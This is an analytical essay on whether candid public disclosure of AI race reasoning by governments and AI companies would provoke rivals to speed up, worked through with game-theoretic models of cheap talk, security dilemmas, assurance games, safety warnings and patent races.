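# Whether candid disclosure of AI race reasoning would itself intensify the race

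## The claim and the terms it uses

Race reasoning is the argument that a country or company must develop artificial intelligence fast because a rival will otherwise develop it first. Government officials and heads of AI companies use it to defend decisions that put other people at risk, such as dropping a safety rule or training a stronger model before the last one is safe. A leader who defends such a decision by saying "we have no choice" seems to owe the people at risk an explanation of why. But if the leader explains in public, the rival hears it too and may become alarmed and speed up, which leaves the leader with less choice than before. Some people conclude that a leader who races for this reason should not disclose it.

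The dilemma has an older and more general form. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that citizens cannot judge some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy", a line that Chinen (2009) quotes in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*. Thompson's remedy is to let citizens decide openly which secrets officials may keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. If the state announces the date, the mafiosi hide and the raid fails, though nobody would call the raid unjust. Race reasoning doesn't quite fit this pattern, because announcing a race does not make racing impossible. If the worry about disclosure is right, the announcement makes rivals speed up, which strengthens the case for racing.

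### Why a leader would owe anyone the reason

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that some people may govern others only because those others have democratically authorized them to, and that authorization works much like consent. Consent does little to justify an act when the person giving it doesn't know what they are agreeing to. It also has to be revocable, and people can't revoke permission for something they don't know about. So the people who authorize power must be able to find out whether officials are using it properly, which means officials must be able to explain what they decided and why. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar applies the point to elections, arguing that voters who lack the information to judge a government's performance can't use the vote to oversee it.

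Appeals to necessity need this kind of checking more than most. Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, explains why in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Suppose officials may override the public's right to know once a threat passes some threshold. When an unforeseen threat appears, they argue for lowering the threshold to meet it. They can repeat the argument for each new threat, and eventually the rule constrains nothing. Race reasoning is especially exposed to this problem because it uses the same necessity to justify both moving fast and withholding the reasons for doing so.

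Lazar is writing about governing power, and a company that trains a dangerous model isn't governing anyone in the ordinary sense. The argument from authorization therefore applies more clearly to a president than to a chief executive. A weaker principle, that people who bear a risk should be able to judge the reason for it, applies to both. It also covers people abroad, who authorized neither leader.

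### Three definitions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear example of race reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his several grounds for not stopping AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, uses "race" differently in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). For him, the race is about chips, models and applications together, and about getting most of the world to use the American versions. This comes close to race reasoning but falls short, because it describes a contest for customers, in which a country can lose ground and win it back. Krishnan doesn't say that anything irreversible happens when a rival gets somewhere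 first.

Candid disclosure means stating in public the race reasoning that actually moves a decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is a good example. An earlier version committed Anthropic to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current version withdraws that commitment on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Calling this candid is a judgement, because outsiders can't see into a company's decisions. The evidence for it is that Anthropic gave the reason alongside the change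 it explains, and that the change was unflattering.

A statement can fall short of candid disclosure in two ways. First, the speaker may give the real reason only in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that President Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" that they weighed every move by whether it kept China from winning. Second, the speaker may give a public reason that is not the real one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that many prominent promoters of the race story profit from it, through investments or looser regulation. If that is true of a particular speaker, the statement is a slogan, and any harm it does is not caused by candour.

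Disclosure intensifies the race if it causes a competitor to develop faster, spend more or take less care than it would have without the disclosure. For example, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but "may feel compelled to do so" if the American race narrative takes hold. This forecast is hard to test because a rival that speeds up after a speech may have planned to do so anyway.

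The claim does not cover the similar case of a rival that speeds up because of something other than a statement of reasons. Arbel and Tokson (2026) give an example in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Competitors redirected their efforts, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. They were responding to the product, and the effect would presumably have been the same if OpenAI had said nothing about why it was building o1.

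### What a leader might disclose, and to whom

People who argue about "openness" in this setting often fail to distinguish between four kinds of content: a motive, an estimate of the rival's position, a plan or timetable, and a condition for stopping.

President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, expresses a motive but gives a rival no dates or technical facts. His claim that the United States is "leading China, and all others" is an estimate of the country's position. Claiming a comfortable lead can weaken the speaker's own argument that racing is necessary, because a country five years ahead has time for caution that a country five weeks ahead does not. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

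The public needs the estimate to judge the motive. Chinen recalls the months before the Iraq war of 2003, when the US government openly gave two reasons for war, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and that he had ties to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Citizens knew the stated motive but couldn't check these claims, which rested partly on classified information. Neither turned out to be true.

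Plans and timetables are more specific, and they give a rival more to act on. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. The recommendation would have become a plan if the government had adopted it. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a timetable for a delay rather than a race. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model.

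It also attached a condition. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said the delay could grow longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei's essay includes a broader condition, that "we would stop" if the company stopped believing that anyone could build AI safely. Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that apply only where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A competitor can learn from that last kind of condition what its own restraint would achieve. So a leader who says nothing for fear of alarming a rival also withholds the terms on which they would slow down. The case for silence about motives does not automatically justify withholding those terms.

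Any such statement reaches foreign rivals, competing laboratories, the home government and the public. A foreign government may look for signs of hostile intent, while a competing laboratory mostly wants to know whether it can slow down without falling behind. Legislators at home may hear an argument for subsidies or lighter regulation, and the public may hear a reason to accept a danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, judges that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. But it adds that the net effect of the new policy depends partly on how other companies react.

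A leader can privately brief legislators or send a message to a foreign government, but cannot tell the public something without the rival hearing it too. Most of the difficulty comes from this difference.

### The security dilemma

The case for silence is based on the fear of a security dilemma, a term from international relations for when steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. For example, one country builds data centres because it fears depending on the other's AI. The other sees only that its rival is growing stronger, so it builds more of its own. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less secure than they began.

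Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race can create this situation. They call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. AI also makes the dilemma harder to escape than some older weapons did. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead.

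Words could matter a good deal under those conditions. A government can't tell from a rival's data centres whether the rival is driven by fear or ambition, and race reasoning contains some of each. In "We must be first, because otherwise they will be", the first half sounds like ambition and the second like fear. A frightened competitor might slow down if reassured, but one set on dominance would not, so the listener's response depends heavily on which half it believes.

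### The argument in five premises

The worry about race talk predates the current AI boom. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. Writers who share this worry generally want governments to stop racing, or to stop thinking in terms of a race, rather than to race in silence. Arbel and Tokson say that if policymakers are trying to dominate a rival, honesty and democratic accountability require them to tell the public. The case for silence starts from the same worry but reaches a different conclusion, which rests on five premises.

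1. *The statement tells a rival something it did not know.* This is false if the rival had already worked out the motive from budgets, product releases or trade rules. The Biden officials kept their bluntest remarks private, but Axios traces American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools to the same motive, and Chinese firms could hardly have missed those.

2. *The rival believes it.* This is false if the rival's analysts dismiss the statement as lobbying, electioneering or bluff. They might have good grounds to. Much race talk is cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker nothing to make, whether or not it is true.

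3. *Believing it, the rival speeds up.* A rival that responded by seeking talks, or by giving up, would refute this. So would one already moving as fast as its money and chips allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no country is certain to race, and that by racing one may cause an opponent to start, "potentially making AGI Racing a self-fulfilling prophecy". They take no position on what to do about an opponent who will race no matter what happens. Against that opponent the premise fails by definition.

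4. *Silence would avoid this.* It would not if the rival learns the same thing another way, from a leak, a talkative colleague or the spending itself. Arbel and Tokson locate the alarming signal in accelerated investment, which a leader cannot hide by declining to explain it. The premise also fails if an unexplained build-up frightens the rival more than an explained one.

5. *That harm outweighs what the public loses by not being told.* No single observation could settle this one, because it compares two losses. It would fail if the rival sped up only slightly. It would also fail if open argument would have exposed a bad estimate and ended a race that nobody needed to run.

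The first four premises form a chain, and a chain of plausible steps is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who gives the first premise a 70 per cent chance, and each of the next three a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That might still be enough to justify silence if the harm were grave, so the argument also needs the fifth premise. The probabilities would also depend on what is disclosed, since a rival very likely knows already that a leader wants to win but very likely doesn't know the date of a training run.

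## What a rival learns from a stated race motive

The first two premises of the case for silence are that a leader who states a race motive tells the rival something it did not know, and that the rival believes it. Game theorists have studied for decades when such statements can be believed, mostly with weapons in mind. They find that a rival can sometimes learn a lot from statements, though often not what they literally say.

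### Cheap talk and costly signals

A costly signal is an act or statement that a speaker with different intentions would lose too much by imitating. Political scientist Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) gives the example of building arms. An adversary may conclude from an expensive build-up that a less determined state would not have paid for it. Slantchev (2004) adds that mobilizing an army both uses up money that the state won't get back and raises its chance of winning a war, which gives it more reason to fight one.

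Cheap talk requires no such sacrifice, but it can still carry information if the speaker has a reason not to lie. Trager imagines an employer who has one well-paid job and one badly paid job to fill and can't check what applicants say about their experience. Normally, every applicant would claim to have plenty. But if the well-paid job is flying a plane and the other is serving drinks on it, an applicant who has never piloted a plane has a very good reason to admit it.

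Threats can work the same way. A state that threatens another may turn it into an enemy that arms, finds allies or strikes first. A state that cares little about the issue won't run that risk, so the threat is evidence that the speaker cares. In 1876 Germany told Russia, privately and very politely, that it could not promise to stay neutral if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. The message took no resources to send, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

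This lends some support to the second premise. If American leaders know that race talk alarms China and talk that way regardless, China has some reason to think they mean it. But that reason is weaker if the speaker gains from the talk. An executive who wants lighter regulation may care far more about persuading Washington than about alarming Beijing. Speakers with different intentions will then say the same thing, so a rival should discount it heavily.

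Trager also finds that very determined states sometimes keep quiet and act like less determined ones, because a threat would give the other side time to prepare. A rival that understands this can't take silence as proof of good intentions.

### Spiral and deterrence

A rival that believes a stated race motive may react in either of two opposite ways. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how the other side responds to threats and concessions, which a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In the spiral model, the other side is frightened, so a threat confirms its fears and leads it to arm, when a concession would have calmed it. In the deterrence model, the other side is ambitious and looking for weakness, so a threat stops it and a concession encourages it to push further.

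Saying "we will win the AI race" could make a frightened Beijing build faster, or persuade an ambitious Beijing that it can't catch up and should spend its money elsewhere. A leader who says it to discourage a rival is relying on the deterrence model, and one who keeps quiet to avoid alarm is relying on the spiral model. Relying on deterrence has an extra weakness because, according to *Deterrence and Perception*, threats can misfire if the two sides have different beliefs about how much harm the threatener can do or how likely it is to do it. Such differences could easily arise with AI because its capabilities are hard to count.

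### A worked example

The spiral model corresponds to an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it thinks the other probably will. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country choosing the row.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
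| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p. Holding back is at least as good when 4 − 4p ≥ 3 − p, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/3. A country therefore holds back only if it thinks the other side has at most a one-in-three chance of racing.

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A will race, so B plans to hold back. Suppose also that leaders who are going to race say "we must win" 90 per cent of the time, while leaders who are not going to race say it 30 per cent of the time, perhaps to please voters. Out of 1,000 leaders like A's, 250 will race, and 225 of them will say it. Of the 750 who won't race, 225 will say it too. If B hears A's leader say "we must win", B should therefore raise its estimate that A will race to 225/450, or 50 per cent.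 Because that is above a third, B races.

If A's leader says nothing, B can reason in the same way. Of the 550 leaders who stay silent, 25 are racers, so the chance that A's leader is a racer falls to 25/550, or about 0.045, and B holds back more confidently than before.

Half of the leaders whose statements led B to race were planning to hold back. Once they see that B will race, they have to race too, because racing together is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. Both countries then get 2 when they could have had 4, which is the harm that people who favour silence worry about.

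What B learns from a stated race motive depends on whether racers talk differently from everyone else and on what B already believed.

| B's starting belief | What happens | B's belief afterwards | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A's leader says "we must win" | 0.50 | Race |
| 0.25 | A's leader chooses silence | 0.045 | Hold back |
| 0.25 | Every leader says it, or a known rule imposes silence on all | 0.25 | Hold back |
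| 0.25 | Silence, when B knows that racers always keep quiet | 0.32 | Hold back, barely |
| 0.40 | A's leader says "we must win" | 0.67 | Race |
| 0.40 | A's leader chooses silence | 0.09 | Hold back |
| 0.40 | A known rule imposes silence on all | 0.40 | Race |

If every leader talks about winning, B learns nothing from hearing one more do it. B also learns nothing from silence if it knows that a rule requires every leader to stay silent. But if only racers are advised to keep their reasons to themselves, other leaders go on talking as before. Silence then comes from all 250 racers and 525 others, so B's belief that a silent leader is racing rises to about 0.32. The advice works best while rivals don't know that anyone is following it.

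The rows that start at 0.40 surprised me less than they would surprise an advocate of silence.

If B starts out suspicious, it will race unless something reassures it, and a rule of silence prevents any reassurance. When leaders can talk freely, 46 per cent of the time they choose not to say "we must win", which lowers B's belief to 0.09, and B holds back. The same habits of speech cause races when B starts out fairly trusting.

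If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p, which exceeds the value of holding back, 4 − 4p, by 1 + p. This difference is positive for every p, so B races even if B is certain that A will hold back, and nothing A's leader says can change B's choice.

A statement could also change what B thinks is at stake. Suppose B hears "whoever wins AI wins" and concludes that holding back alone is worth −6, where it had thought it was worth 0. B's threshold for racing then drops from a third to a ninth, so B races even though its belief about A's intentions is still 0.25.

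Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race to superintelligence or pause, and find four possible situations. Both states pause if both fear losing control of the AI enough. Both race if neither fears it enough, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In an uneven contest, the leader may pause while the laggard races. The fourth situation, "Trust", is the only one in which the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other's intentions. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause easier to sustain. If they are right, stated motives may come to matter more between states that would now race whatever their rival said.

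### Why a committed racer might talk peace

The 90 and 30 per cent in the example are assumptions, and the first is questionable. A leader who is going to race would still like the rival to hold back, since racing alone is worth 3 and racing together only 2, so it would be odd for the leader to announce the plan.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models leaders who choose their words knowing that a rival will learn from them. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build a weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, which may be financial or political, but not the other's. A country loses d if only its rival has the weapon and gains μ if only it does. Countries with c below μ build whatever their rival does. All the others would prefer that nobody built, but would rather build than be the only one without the weapon.

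Without any communication, a tiny number of committed racers can be enough to make everyone build. Suppose they are 1 per cent of all countries. Countries that would build if they faced a 1 per cent risk then build too, which raises the risk to perhaps 5 per cent. Countries that would build at 5 per cent then do so, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this process leads every country to build if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of countries whose cost is c or less. The condition holds, for example, if costs are spread evenly, but fails if countries with low costs are rare enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had blamed spirals partly on leaders who failed to understand them, but the leaders in this model race even though they understand the spiral perfectly.

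Baliga and Sjöström then allow each country to say "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides. The obvious arrangement, in which the countries keenest to build say Hawk and the rest say Dove, still ends in an arms race every time. But they find a stranger one that works:

- The committed racers say Dove, along with a few others almost as keen to build, because they want the rival to stay unarmed.
- The most peaceful countries also say Dove, and mean it.
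- Only countries in between say Hawk. They care most about matching whatever the other side does, and saying Hawk removes the uncertainty.

If both countries say Dove, peaceful countries hold back, and occasionally a committed racer takes advantage of a peaceful country. If both say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. When committed racers are rare enough, nearly every meeting is between two peaceful countries, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

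In this arrangement, "we must win" is evidence that the speaker is not a committed racer. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a racer who talked peace is Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Ronald Reagan, by contrast, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms control agreements with it. Hawkish words can still do harm here, since a Hawk who meets a Dove ends up in an arms race.

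The result has limits. The model always has another equilibrium, in which countries ignore each other's statements. The near-certain peace also requires that very few countries want to race alone, which is doubtful if the first to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage. And the model assumes that each country speaks with one voice, whereas American race talk comes from the White House, Congress and several companies. Still, the model does show that racers who announce their plans 90 per cent of the time are probably talking to voters, legislators or investors rather than to the rival, who overhears them.

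*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) is more pessimistic about talk. In its model, the countries are unsure about a fact that affects them both, whether attacking first is advantageous, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading. A country whose reading favors attack will not cooperate. A country whose reading is slightly less favorable to attack worries that the other's is more favorable, so it doesn't cooperate either, and the same worry applies at the next less favorable reading. Cooperation can fail even when each side is certain that the other is trustworthy. Letting the countries talk first does not help in the versions Acharya and Ramsay study, though they could not prove this in general. AI involves the same kind of uncertainty, about whether getting there first brings a lasting advantage.

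### Provocation by a third party

In both of those models everyone races unless talk prevents it, so talk cannot make matters worse. It can do so only if some countries would otherwise hold back. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) starts from that situation and adds a third person, an "extremist" who can only talk. He lives in country A, knows what A's leader is really like, and has well-known views.

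A hawkish extremist wants A to act aggressively. He can't persuade A's leader directly, because the leader already knows everything the extremist knows. So he provokes B in public. This makes B more likely to act aggressively, and A's leader, expecting this, becomes more likely to do so too. The extremist does this only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise have held back. His provocation makes conflict more likely, and both leaders would be better off without him.

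The extremist's silence also makes conflict more likely, because B can infer from it that A's leader is probably not a persuadable moderate, the type most likely to keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. The effect is smaller if the extremist may not know what his leader is like, since B can then infer less from his silence.

All of this holds only if aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other, as in the spiral model. If B would respond to aggression by backing down, the hawk's words have no effect. In a spiral, nobody learns anything from a known pacifist's appeal for restraint, because the pacifist would make it whatever the facts were.

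An executive or senator could taunt China in public so that a hesitant president feels obliged to race. Race talk would then do real harm, but that is an odd argument for keeping a leader's reasons secret, because the person taunting China wants a race and has no reason to follow advice about avoiding one.

### What if the rival already knows?

The first premise is weakest where chip controls and spending on data centres have already revealed the motive. If B thinks, on that evidence, that A is 95 per cent likely to race, hearing "we must win" raises the estimate to about 98 per cent and does not change B's decision to race.

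A data centre is weak evidence of a race motive, because it earns money and a company with no interest in beating China would build one too. Export controls are stronger evidence, because they cost American firms sales, and a government that didn't mind coming second would have less reason to accept that loss. Neither shows whether the motive is fear or ambition.

A public statement can also matter when it tells a rival nothing new, because it can turn something both governments already know into common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation, country A's leader learns nothing from an extremist's message but acts on it because country B's leader has heard it too. They also consider a leader who loses popularity by failing to respond to a provocation. If that loss is large enough,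 the only equilibrium is one in which provocations work. A Chinese government that had quietly drawn its own conclusions about American motives could ignore them more easily than a speech its own hardliners had watched.

Common knowledge can also help keep the peace. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish misreading what a rival did from not knowing how the rival read what you did, which they call misunderstanding. In 2022 China's defence minister said that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. Americans heard an escalation, while the Chinese side said he was restating existing policy. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters, the two sides eventually return to cooperation if both can see when a misreading has occurred, but conflict can become permanent if misreadings are private. If a leader says nothing,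 the rival draws its own conclusions from satellite photographs and budget figures, and the leader doesn't learn what they are.

So the first premise can be true even if a rival already knows the motive, but only if the statement makes something common knowledge that wasn't before. After years of speeches about beating China, one more can hardly do that. A president who had always denied racing could do it by admitting to it.

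### Conditional statements

A leader who races only because a rival would otherwise get there first could say either "we will win" or "we would stop if others verifiably did." The second statement follows from the leader's reasoning, because the reason to race disappears when every serious rival stops. A leader who gives this reasoning but won't agree to stop if others verifiably do must have some other motive, such as profit or dominance. John F. Kennedy made this kind of conditional statement in 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The September 2026 call for an AI slowdown raises the same question of what each developer would do if the others agreed.

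In the assurance game, each side wants the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. Even a committed racer would therefore ask for mutual restraint, so the request is weak evidence that the speaker would hold back. The rival needs to know whether the speaker would keep the bargain once the rival had stopped. It would with the original values, where mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5.

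The word "verifiably" can change this. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have a probability q of catching a secret racer in time for the other side to resume, after which both race and get 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q. This is less than 4 if q is above a third, so the speaker would want to keep the promise. At q = 2/3, cheating is worth 3, as in the original assurance game. The side that held back is also safer, since it gets 4/3 on average when the other cheats, instead of 0. It therefore needs much less trust in the other side, and can reasonably hold back even if it puts the chance of cheating as high as 60 per cent.

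Where inspection is weak, a speaker can make a promise of restraint more believable by giving something up. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains that this works only if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The two sides start with a small act of restraint before attempting a large one. The first step must be risky enough that a racer would rather exploit the opportunity than imitate it, but safe enough that a sincere player will take it. Kydd finds that such a step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

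People are harder to reassure than that. In Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 321 participants, mostly students, played a two-round version for money. Some players were peaceful, meaning their payoffs made them prefer mutual cooperation, while others did better by exploiting a partner. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from peaceful players. When it was worth twice as much, nearly 85 per cent did, but peaceful players were less willing to take the risk. Peaceful pairs cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But when players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a peaceful partner, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes.

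By this standard, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by about six weeks is a small first step. A company that intended to race might accept such a delay to help its reputation, so competitors should learn only a little from it. A year's delay would be much stronger evidence, but it would also be a bigger risk for a sincere company.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that leaders who sincerely want to cooperate can show it just by saying so, provided businesses make costly adjustments in the expectation of cooperation. An AI company might be in a similar position if its investors and customers began to plan for a pause as soon as it offered one. Without such adjustments, or inspections, a rival has little reason to believe "we would stop if you did". But it has no better reason to believe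 "we will win", and it can at least test the conditional statement.

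## How news of one competitor's progress changes another's pace

Race reasoning usually includes information about who is ahead as well as a motive. A leader who says "we can't slow down, because they are right behind us" tells the rival that the contest is close, and one who boasts of a comfortable lead tells the rival to expect to lose. The third premise of the case for silence is that a rival who believes what it hears will speed up. Economists who study research races have worked out fairly exactly when news about who is ahead has that effect, and sometimes the rival slows down instead.

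### A safety warning that hints at progress

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders patch them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could do this. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of a laboratory whose warning reaches defenders and a competitor at the same time.

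When a laboratory finishes a safety evaluation, it alone knows whether the evaluation produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether its research has reached an advanced stage. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. If the laboratory has evidence, it can publish a warning or keep quiet. It can't fake a warning without evidence. The burden of publishing, such as the work of removing details that attackers could use, varies from case to case. The laboratory benefits from publishing because defenders act on the warning and make an accident less likely, and an outside reward for reporting may add to that benefit.

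The rival sees only whether a warning has appeared, then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing a training run forward. Speeding up is worth more if the laboratory is advanced, because the rival can still win back part of the market by moving early. But the warning also confirms a danger, which makes rushing riskier for the rival too.

In Ding's numerical example, a rival that speeds up after a warning gains 4 if the laboratory is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't. If m is the probability that the laboratory is advanced, speeding up is worthwhile when 4m − 6(1 − m) ≥ 0, or m ≥ 0.6. Of the laboratories with dangerous findings, 70 per cent are advanced, which is above that threshold, so the rival would speed up every time if an authority published every dangerous finding.

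But laboratories choose what to publish, and the advanced ones have more to lose. Suppose an advanced laboratory loses 3 when its rival pursues it, and a less advanced one loses only 1. Suppose also that a laboratory gains 4 from reporting, and that the loss from publishing itself is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12.

If the rival sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would publish only when the cost of doing so was below 1, and a less advanced one when it was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then publish about 8 per cent of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones 25 per cent. Only 44 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, too few to make speeding up worthwhile for the rival. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish whenever the cost was below 4. Advanced laboratories would then send 70 per cent of the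 warnings, enough to make the rival want to speed up.

The outcome therefore falls in between, and the rival speeds up after 60.6 per cent of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18.2 per cent of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones 28.3 per cent. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. If two laboratories have the same evidence and the same publishing cost of 3, only the less advanced one warns the public.

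A larger reward for reporting doesn't solve this. If it raises the return from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival now speeds up every time, and the warnings go from slightly reducing the risk of an accident to increasing it on balance. An auditor would hardly notice the change, because the warnings would still be accurate and the share of them from advanced laboratories would rise only from 60 to 61 per cent. Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward, because a laboratory that reports only to avoid an accident that would also harm itself will keep quiet if it expects the rival's speeding up to do more harm than the warning prevents.

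The chance of pursuit falls to 8.3 per cent if the laboratory can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders, without the rival finding out. Because fewer people act on a confidential report, the return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that reports this way gives up 0.25 but avoids a loss of 3 if the rival would have chased it. It therefore prefers the confidential channel when the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.3 per cent. The chance cannot stay above that level, because every advanced laboratory would then leave the public channel and the rival would have no reason to chase the remaining warnings.

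| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 60.6% | 8.3% |
| Share of public warnings from advanced laboratories | 60% | 60% |
| Dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report | 18.2% | 31.3%, a third of them confidentially |
| Dangerous findings that other laboratories report | 28.3% | 32.6% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | −0.159 |

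This model covers warnings and progress. Nobody in it says why they are racing, so 60.6 and 8.3 per cent are not estimates of what candid disclosure would do. A rival can check the evidence that comes with a warning but has to take a stated motive on trust. The confidential channel also relies on a few defenders being able to patch software on behalf of everyone else, so the laboratory loses little by leaving the rival out. But if disclosure is meant to let the public judge a decision, a small group cannot stand in for the public in the same way.

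Ding gives one example of a real competitor reacting to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This supports the third premise for news about progress. It counts against the fourth, that silence would avoid the harm, because the news reached OpenAI as a rumour.

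### When a lead discourages the rival

Other economists have found that disclosure can make a rival give up. Ding discusses two recent examples. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a firm's rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the firm announcing them has pulled further ahead. In their model, firms disclose a milestone when the lead discourages rivals more than the proof of feasibility encourages them.

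How a rival responds to news of a competitor's progress depends on whether it can still compete for the lead. Ding assumes that it can, so the competitor's progress makes early investment more valuable. If the lead were insurmountable, that progress would make early investment less valuable, and the news would discourage the rival.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) shows both effects within a single race. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm continuously chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes its next breakthrough more likely but costs more. When each firm knows the other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard once its rival has one. A firm that already has one works harder once its rival catches up, because the next breakthrough wins the patent.

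The size of the effect depends on the details, but a simple case illustrates it. Suppose the patent is worth 1, effort of e costs e²/2 per unit of time, and the firms do not discount the future. Kocourek's equations then give the following efforts.

| The firm's own position | Effort when its rival has no breakthrough | Effort when its rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough yet | 0.36 | 0.25 |
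| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A rival's success reduces effort by about 30 per cent in a firm that is behind and raises it by about 75 per cent in a firm that has kept up.

Kocourek considers firms that can either hide a breakthrough or prove it without giving away the technology. A firm reveals its success immediately only if the research is hard, because its rival is then probably still behind and likely to stay there for a while. If the research is easy, the rival will soon catch up, and neither firm ever reveals anything. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would like one of them to reveal a success but waits for the other to do it.

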